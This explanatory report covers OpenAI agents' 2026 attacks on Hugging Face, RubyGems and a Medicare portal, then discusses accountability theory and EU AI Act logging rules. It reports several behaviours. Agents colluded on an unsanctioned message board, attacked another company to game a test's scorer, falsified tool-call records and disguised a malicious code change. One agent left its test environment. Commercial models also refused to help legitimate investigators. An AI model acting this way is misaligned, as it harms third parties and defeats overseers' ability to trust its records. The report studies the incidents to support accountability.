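Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters.

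Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the agents' actions by matching two sets of logs. The agents had used a computer outside both companies as a base, and the staff retrieved some of the logs from it while stopping the attack. These contained the commands that the agents had sent. The second set came from Hugging Face's own systems and recorded what those systems had done. If a command appears in the first set and its effect appears in the second at the right time, investigators can be fairly sure that the command caused the effect. With only its own logs, Hugging Face would have had to guess many of the commands from their effects.

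noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Investigators recovered 17,613 actions, and 44 per cent of them took place on a single day. The first and last actions were just under four and a half days apart, so the agents averaged more than 160 recovered actions an hour. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to correct its account on this point. Dubach doesn't count such corrections as failures if companies date them and say what changed.

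The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. Most of the recovered actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). This made the evidence harder to interpret, because investigators had to find the minority that had changed something.

Hugging Face's timeline also refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one. An investigation inside OpenAI later counted about 700. Hugging Face had reconstructed the actions in great detail but couldn't tell how many agents had taken them, because many agents that work from the same base and share their discoveries look much like one very active agent from the outside.

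### Why models had to read the logs

Hugging Face had to know quickly which credentials to replace, and nobody could have read the whole log in time. The company therefore gave the log to its own agents, which took hours instead of days to assemble a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

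The records inside OpenAI were far larger. Outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and many were several million tokens long. If each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days on site. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed them, 400 million tokens a minute, models could process the same amount of text in a little over three minutes.

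### Six days inside OpenAI

These investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

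The investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. To check how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. This check resembles the measure of attribution completeness described earlier, but it covers only the link from a message to its author, not the whole chain back to a person.

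Even the agents' names confused the investigators. The agents chose their own names, and two central agents picked ones that began with "PHASEONE". The investigators thought this meant the first phase of a project until their third visit.

One of these two agents sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 agents had received work that traced back to it. So investigators could identify an organiser, but they could not say whether the attack would have happened without it. To find out, they would have had to rerun the tests without that agent.

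It is also hard to say on whose authority the agents acted. OpenAI's staff started the evaluation, and its instructions limited each agent to one specific flaw in its target. But the agents also received requests from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. One researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. OpenAI was clearly the principal, but nobody there had authorised an attack on another company.

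### Two accounts of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. The inference was reasonable because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared related to such tests.

Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' chains of thought, concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could deceive it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that some agents joined for other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task. Hugging Face's inference was therefore partly right, but a complete list of actions had not been enough to identify the most common motive.

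Chains of thought from such long, difficult tasks are fairly good evidence, but they do not explain why the agents were willing to attack another company. The test probably contributed. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent at a time when agents could already use a message board.

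Researchers could test each of these counterfactual claims, for instance by giving the same model only solvable tasks or by comparing it with a version that had no access to a message board in training. Wijk and colleagues could do neither, because they had no access to the internal model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The precaution is understandable, but it prevented the most informative experiments. The investigators also don't know why so many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July.

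### False entries in the record

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that an agent had deliberately falsified the record of a tool call.

The figure is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, not the share of entries that were false. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The search missed some instances, so the investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher, and they can't rule out subtler, undetected falsification. They doubt there was much of it, because they would then have expected to find some moderately sophisticated cases too.

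The agents were apparently trying to deceive the scoring program. They had concluded from a paper about the test that their transcripts would be checked for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, but the record is just as misleading to an investigator either way. Tamper-evident logs would not have helped much, because the entries were already false when they were written.

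The transcripts also gave only approximate times for the start and end of a run, and none for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators saw no sign that an agent had succeeded in altering messages, and they think it unlikely, but they had no transcripts from that day.

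### A participant as the analyst

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which had also powered about a twentieth of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the model's reports came to well over a thousand pages and were often hard to follow, so they had to trust much of what it wrote.

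The investigators were more worried about bias, because the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, its review suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

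Wijk and colleagues found no instance of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Undetected lies would affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the message board comes from a search for fixed text, which anyone with the data could repeat. The descriptions of what the agents were thinking depend much more on the model's summaries and choice of examples. Having a model from another developer read the same transcripts, as Hugging Face did with its own logs, would be a sensible precaution, though the second model may miss some of the same things as the first.

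### Who set the limits

OpenAI decided much of what the investigators could examine. It set the period and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the dates Fortune (2026) gives for it. The period therefore excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

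OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so some of the others appear only as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

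Critics object that a company under investigation should not have this much control, and some suspect that OpenAI locked the internal model away partly to protect research secrets. The investigators' experience only weakly supports that suspicion. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied far more transcripts, which changed the report considerably. The objection to the scope is stronger, because data from one week in July could not show where the behaviour came from, however openly OpenAI shared it.

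METR had asked for more than this before its own investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

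In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this can include training data, source code and versions of models saved during training. This is much closer to what METR had asked for, but none of the four assignments ITPro describes is an inquiry into the July attack. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

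### RubyGems and a familiar pattern

Hugging Face could compare credentials with OpenAI, but in the RubyGems case outsiders had to identify the agents by their patterns of behavior. On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced that the library was under a major attack and had stopped accepting new users. He reported hundreds of suspicious packages, and later counts exceeded 2,000. Nobody publicly connected them with OpenAI until September, when Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published their analysis.

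*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises the researchers' evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their name, their author's name or a made-up email address. The code looked as if a language model had written it. The packages also fetched files similar to those another group of agents had fetched from the web, and used similar methods. The researchers had helped expose that group a week earlier, when they found agents communicating through disused public wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own.

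These clues differ a lot in strength. Anyone can type "oai", and somebody who wanted to cast suspicion on OpenAI probably would. Code written by a language model is too common to point to any one company. Willison finds the similarity to the wiki agents most convincing, and he is probably right, because it is the only clue that compares the packages with agents of known origin. It would also have been hard to fake in May, when hardly anyone could have known how the wiki agents behaved. Still, two companies' agents might develop the same habits, so the evidence made OpenAI the likely source but did not prove it. OpenAI then confirmed the link.

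The agents' purpose is partly clear. A comment in one package describes it as a tool for collecting documents from the London borough of Southwark, and many of the packages gathered public information from British government websites. It is unclear why agents would use a software library to obtain documents that anyone can open in a browser. They may have had no ordinary access to the internet. In the same week, OpenAI was training agents on some tasks that required outside files, but any connection between that training and the packages is a guess.

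Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and chose not to say so. The first would be a failure of traceability. In the second case, OpenAI would have had a trace but RubyGems would not, because OpenAI withheld it.

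### When only one side knows

The Medicare case shows how long such a gap can last. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. OpenAI's agents reportedly accessed one of its portals on 18 June. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Between 10 and 40 of those days passed after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. During that time OpenAI could trace the action, but the organisation that ran the portal could not act on the trace because it had not received it.

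There may be many more such cases. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not always mean that it attacked somebody. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Inc. Russia reports that the state also claims OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, mostly in cases that had not become public.

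The complaint also contains some evidence that OpenAI has become faster at noticing such incidents. On 20 September, an agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes. In July, it took OpenAI eleven days from the first recorded action in the Hugging Face attack to discover that its agents were responsible. But the September run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened.

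The table classifies the three main cases under the earlier two-by-two scheme as they stood on each date. "Partly" appears often because investigators could usually identify the company before they could identify the run, and could usually tell what the agent was immediately trying to do before they could tell why it did it that way.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Traced? | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
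| Hugging Face | 16 July | No: model and operator unknown | No |
| | 20 July | Partly: to OpenAI and one evaluation | No |
| | 26 August | Largely: to two models and about 700 agents | Partly: stated motives known, role of training untested |
| RubyGems | 12 May | No | No |
| | 12 September | Probably: to OpenAI, from the agents' habits | Partly: the agents were collecting public documents |
| | After OpenAI's confirmation | Partly: to OpenAI | Partly: reason for the route still unclear |
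| Medicare | 18 June | No | No |
| | August | Partly: to OpenAI's agents, but only OpenAI knew | No |
| | 10 September | Partly: the government also knew | No |

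## Does accountability need a trace, an explanation or both?

By late August 2026, investigators had largely traced the Hugging Face attack and partly explained it. Whether that is enough depends on what people want from OpenAI. Hugging Face might want money for the clean-up, while other companies might care more about whether it will happen to them.

Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adopts it for public bodies. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) finds roughly the same structure in many fields, although it also cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental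 organisations that counted 113 different conceptions of accountability. Logs and explanations are useful in this process, but neither obliges anyone to take part in it.

IBM's *Accountability of AI agent actions risk for AI* (2025) warns that without documented decisions and assigned responsibility, nobody may be able to determine liability. How serious that is depends on what people need to do. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies the public expects when a service fails: correction of the error, sanctions, compensation, and a guarantee that it won't happen again. These correspond closely to four tasks for people dealing with an AI system: contesting a decision, blaming someone, compensating the victim, and preventing a repeat.

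### What each task requires

Compensation requires the least tracing and explanation. If the purchasing agent pays €40,000 to a thief, the company still owes the supplier €40,000, whichever agent made the mistake and whatever went on inside the network. To claim money from OpenAI, Hugging Face would need a trace that leads to the company, but not to a particular one of the 700 agents. Sometimes even that trace is unnecessary. Matthias (2004) points out in *The responsibility gap* that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. An insurer would still want proof of the loss, and a fund reserved for AI accidents would want evidence that an AI system was involved.

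Blame requires a trace to a particular person or organisation and an explanation, mostly of what they intended, knew and could control. The cause of the error matters only as far as it affects what people could have foreseen. Suppose the trace leads to the finance manager, who let the agent pay up to €50,000 without a phone call to the supplier. If a forged email redirected the payment, the manager should probably have seen it coming, because that kind of fraud is older than AI agents. The manager has a better excuse if the agent mixed up two suppliers for no reason that anyone can find.

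Someone who contests a decision needs to know the grounds for it. Suppose that after the theft, the agent starts to block suspicious payments, and a small supplier doesn't get its money. If the company says that the supplier changed its bank details twice in a month, the supplier can show that another firm with a similar name made the changes. To contest the block, the supplier needs to know what data the agent used and who can reverse the decision, which is a small part of a full trace, but it doesn't need an attribution graph. The company could even leave the agent's decision unexplained, have an employee decide the case afresh, and give the supplier the employee's reasons.

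But an explanation of a single decision can't reveal an unfair pattern. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will be arrested again after their release. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. ProPublica had to compare error rates across many people to find this.

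To prevent a repeat, somebody has to know what to change, and a shallow explanation is often enough. If a company knows that forged emails can redirect its payments, it can require a phone call whenever bank details change, even if it never learns which of its four agents paid. Without an explanation, it can still cut the agent's limit to €1,000 or take away its credential, but it loses much of the benefit of having an agent. A trace becomes essential when the victim can't change the cause itself. RubyGems could stop accepting new users in May without knowing who was attacking it, but only OpenAI could change how it trained and contained its agents, and RubyGems didn't know that OpenAI was the company to ask.

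| Task | Does it need a trace? | Does it need an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate the victim | Only to someone who has to pay, and hardly at all if insurance or a fund pays | No |
| Blame someone | Yes, to a particular person or organisation | Yes, of what they knew and could control |
| Contest a decision | Partly, to the data used and to someone who can reverse the decision | Yes, of the grounds, unless a person decides afresh |
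| Prevent a repeat | Only if the victim can't fix the cause | Yes, of a cause that somebody can change, or else only crude restrictions are possible |

Some bodies ask for both a trace and an explanation. According to *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, an ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE recommends that automated weapons have audit trails and responsible human operators, and that adaptive systems explain their reasoning to operators. This is sensible for weapons, where all four tasks can matter. For a program that refunds €10 train tickets, a quick refund and a person to complain to may be enough.

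### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability she described. The best known is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to attribute moral responsibility for it. The other three are that developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software without being liable for it.

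A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Designers, programmers, managers and hospital staff all had some part in how it worked. The manufacturer couldn't reproduce one of the fatal faults until Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, explained that the operator had to type quickly to trigger it. Knowing what had gone wrong in the machine didn't settle which of these contributors deserved blame.

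A better trace solves the problem of many hands if the difficulty is that nobody knows who did what. It doesn't help much with diffuse causation, where each person's part may be known but small. A log also can't change a contract in which the seller of a model accepts no liability. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility gaps come from the way people structure delegation, not from complexity. That fits the purchasing company quite well, because its payment system has only a few parts, but nobody decided who would be responsible for the limit below which the agent could pay without a phone call.

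### Nobody who could have known

Matthias makes a different argument, in which even a perfect trace would not lead to anyone who deserves blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect, so the operator is responsible while the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

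A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody chose this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Because Matthias also thinks society can't realistically do without such machines, he concludes that there will be more and more machine actions for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap.

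The purchasing agent doesn't fit the argument exactly, because its weights don't change while it works. But its behaviour depends on emails and database entries its developers never saw, so they have similar difficulty predicting it. Matthias also observes that an autonomous agent can act beyond its creator's "observation horizon", so that the creator learns of a fault only much later. This happened to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

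The premise about foresight is the weakest. People can often predict a learning machine statistically, but Matthias dismisses this in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Suppose the company knows that its agent misdirects one payment in a thousand, independently of the others, and that it makes 1,000 payments a month. The probability of at least one error in a month is

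1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

and over a year it is more than 99.99 per cent. Nobody could have said which payment would go wrong, but the manager could have known that one almost certainly would, and could have arranged checks. That seems to be enough foresight to make the manager responsible for the lack of checks, though not for having chosen the wrong account. The argument is stronger for errors of a kind that nobody had seen or had reason to test for.

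### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps, and that systems that don't learn can cause them too. They think Matthias found only one, which they call the culpability gap. For example, an automated car might be involved in a crash that its driver, manufacturer, software suppliers and regulators could not individually have predicted or prevented, so each has a valid excuse.

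A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a program's diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists when officials can't give citizens the explanation they owe them. This can happen without any neural network, because programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, now hold much of the discretion that case workers once had, and the public rarely sees their work. Finally, an active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

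Better explanations would help the doctor most. A trace may be more useful to a citizen whose file contains a mistake, since the data could have passed through so many organisations that the citizen doesn't know which one to ask. Neither would help much with a manager who sincerely believes the harm a product does is somebody else's concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the belief that a new technical or legal tool can close the gaps by itself. The belief that complete logs would make AI companies accountable is a fair example.

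### A person who understands the system

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for meaningful human control, mainly for weapons. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and its actions must meet a "tracing condition", which requires more than linking them to a named person.

"Tracing" here comes from moral philosophy, not from record-keeping. A drunk driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it anyway, because the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to several people and machines. Among those who design, programme, operate or deploy a system, there must be at least one person who

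(a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and

(b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of what the system does and their role in it.

A company can keep perfect logs and still fail this test if the records lead to a finance manager who thought the agent only drafted payments for someone else to approve. A company with no logs might pass if a director understood the risks of letting four agents share a credential and accepted that suppliers would rightly be angry with him if something went wrong.

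One person has to meet both parts, which is difficult in a large organisation. When OpenAI failed to act on the agents' message board in June, the company arguably had all the knowledge it needed, but that knowledge was spread across several people.

The condition can also move responsibility away from the person at the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the system will allow them to do their duty, and may be responsible for a collision if they could have checked and didn't. But the pilot also has to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. A seller that hides its model's reasoning and offers no way to test it would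 breach this duty.

Whoever is appointed to be accountable must also be able to do the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that current military procedures will always keep a commander in control of autonomous weapons. Before using such a weapon, the commander would have to judge, among other things, its range, whether it could comply with the law in that place, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A commander may be officially required to consider all this without being able to do it. The same applies to a company that names an accountable owner for every agent but doesn't train the owners.

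The phrase "in a position to understand" could cover everyone who has the manual if read loosely, or no one if read very strictly, since nobody fully understands a large language model.

### Who chose the black box?

Kroll rejects the idea that a system can be too mysterious for anyone to answer for it. Somebody decided that the system was good enough for its purpose, and others can examine that person's reasons. Kroll therefore calls it a category error to say that a system is inscrutable, because the claim treats a decision by people as a property of a machine. On this view, a company that uses a system without knowing whether it is adequate has committed malpractice.

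On this view, people can understand a system without following its computation. They can study its design, including its requirements, the alternatives its developers rejected and the tests it passed, or they can study its inputs, outputs and effects. For the misdirected payment, Kroll would want to know who gave the agent a bank credential and on what evidence, which people can find out without explaining the model's 70 billion weights.

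Kroll applies the same reasoning to replay, arguing that because computers are deterministic, a run that can't be repeated is the result of poor engineering. This criticism is a little harsh if exact replay makes a model several times slower, and much fairer if systems such as Detent work as well as reported. But it applies to the company that runs the model. If a commercial service doesn't offer exact replay, its customers can only choose whether to rely on the service.

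The RubyGems attack is a good test of this argument because the victims didn't know whose agents were responsible. Kroll is right that somebody had chosen to run those agents and could have explained why. But until September, nobody outside OpenAI had grounds to demand that explanation from OpenAI rather than from any other company. Finding out whom to ask requires a trace, so Kroll's argument weakens the case for explaining networks but not the case for traces.

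### Is there a gap at all?

Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap, or that it matters. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap once the concepts are clear. People can respond to harm by holding designers, programmers or users to account, or by changing the technology to do better in future. Tigard also notes that human adults often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions, yet others still hold them responsible. Vallor and Vierkant make a similar point in *Find the Gap* (2024), citing evidence from cognitive science that people have limited knowledge of and control over what they do.

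*Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) raises two difficulties for Tigard. It is unclear how to ensure that measures against designers match the harm attributable to the network. And although debugging is an appropriate response to a malfunction, it doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

Only part of Tigard's reply applies when the operator is unknown. RubyGems could take a forward-looking measure, such as blocking new users, without knowing who the operator was, but it needed a name to hold a designer or user to account.

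Peter Königs (2022) accepts that there may be responsibility gaps but thinks we needn't worry much about them. He holds that a gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. A negligent manufacturer or operator is still blameworthy, however autonomous the machine, so both still have an incentive to take care. Champagne (2025) describes this argument in order to reject it in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*.

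Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, much as a calamity is by definition bad. This is partly a dispute about words, and calling the gap a problem doesn't show how large it is. Champagne also argues that the builders of a truly autonomous robot have no causal link to its particular decisions. Even if that is true of future robots, it isn't true of the purchasing agent, because its developers trained its weights and its owner connected it to a bank account.

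A more practical objection to Königs is that blame deters careless people only if they expect to be found. Suppose an operator can save €10,000 by skipping safety checks but would have to pay €40,000 if the agent caused harm and somebody traced it to the operator. Even if harm is certain, skipping the checks saves money on average whenever the chance of being traced is below 25 per cent. The operator deserves blame in every case but has little reason to care. There may be no responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense, since someone is guilty, but the victim can't find out who.

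Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, makes the opposite complaint, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. To choose among the candidates, Gong (2025) proposes giving primary responsibility to people who voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit from it. For the €40,000, that might be the director who gave the agent its credential to save on wages. The rule is attractive because it doesn't automatically assign responsibility to whoever happened to be on duty. But it has the same limitation when an agent has no known operator, because it only describes the kind of person to look for.

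### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine accepts a treatment whose mechanism is unknown once careful tests have established its effects, and that the same standard should apply to AI. If an AI system detects tumours more reliably than specialists, requiring explanations could lead to more deaths.

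*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025) describes a case in which a program gives a doctor a cancer diagnosis for a patient, and the doctor doesn't know how the program reached it or how anyone could have prevented a mistake. Some conclude that nobody in such a case has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. But on London's view, the doctor can answer for relying on a well-tested program, just as they can for prescribing aspirin.

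Kroll similarly points out that doctors can't foresee every outcome, yet society still judges them by a standard of care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that this settles the matter for AI. They discuss a similar argument, that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Engineers have had centuries to agree on what reasonable care is for bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is difficult to decide this for a system whose behaviour depends on so many people.

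The comparison with medicine fails for an unknown agent. A clinical trial tests a particular drug and dose, and its results apply to a patient only if the patient gets that drug. Pharmacies keep batch numbers for this reason. If nobody knows which model, instructions and tools an agent had, nobody can tell whether that combination was tested. Even for a known agent, tests with genuine invoices reveal little about how it handles forged emails. London's argument therefore makes explanations less necessary but traces more necessary, because people who rely on tested effects need to know that the agent is the one that was tested.

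### The nearest human

Traces can also do harm, because they can direct blame at someone who had little control over the system. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame in this way when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

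Suppose the purchasing company responds to the theft by having a clerk approve every payment. The agent prepares 400 payments a day, which leaves the clerk 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without a break. The screen shows the supplier, the amount and an account number, but not the email that changed the number. When another €40,000 goes missing, the log contains the clerk's name, the time of the approval and a valid signature. The company can then dismiss the clerk for approving a payment that the clerk had little means of checking.

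Automation makes this more likely. *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kroll, 2020) describes a paradox in which fewer people become responsible for more output, so each person matters more but gets less practice at the work they supervise. According to an essay on AIhub, these people take the blame for failures and also quietly correct the system's mistakes, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. If the clerk stops twenty bad payments in a year, the company may conclude that its agent hardly ever makes any.

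Matthias made control a condition of responsibility because he wanted to avoid this injustice. The tracing condition also gives the clerk some protection. The clerk knows that colleagues will be angry about a lost €40,000 but isn't in a position to understand how the agent chose the account, so the trace has to continue to someone who could understand it. A rule that every agent must have a responsible human operator protects the clerk much less, because a company can satisfy it by appointing the clerk as the operator.

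Better records can help if they cover the conditions people worked under as well as what they signed. An investigator would want to know what the clerk's screen displayed, how many payments were waiting, who decided that 72 seconds was enough, and whether the clerk could refuse a payment without a reprimand.

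## What does the law require when the cause cannot be shown?

A court has to decide a case even if nobody can show why an AI system acted as it did. The person claiming compensation usually has to prove what caused the harm, so missing evidence tends to help the defendant. Some newer rules require companies to keep records or give reasons. Others let a court presume a cause that the victim can't prove, or stop a company from blaming its software.

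### Six months of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and certain uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness (Annex III). Paying a company's suppliers is not one of those uses, so Article 12 would not require the purchasing company to log anything its agent does.

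For most high-risk systems, the Act specifies what the logs are for and lets developers decide what goes in them. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the 2024 text, lists the purposes as identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and monitoring its operation in use; the list does not include helping a victim prove a claim.

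The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. According to the copy of the Act published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could use these records to identify the run and the people involved, but could not replay the run, because the required contents don't include the model version or settings.

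Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system (appliedAI Institute). Six months would have been enough in the RubyGems case, where it took about four months to identify the agents' owner, but if an annual audit finds an error after nine months, the relevant logs could already be deleted.

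These duties also apply to each system separately. An opinion piece in the Observer describes a future patient who receives the wrong medicine after a diagnostic agent, a prescribing agent and a pharmacy's agent have all handled the case. Each company may be able to show what its own agent did, but none has recorded what passed between the agents. The piece argues that companies have little reason to record these handoffs, because the records would show who was to blame.

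### Sixteen more months without them

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date did not change.

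Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but other systems have no final deadline. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this a structural gap in the law. The gap is probably smaller for agents, because a provider that replaces the underlying model every few months may soon make a significant change.

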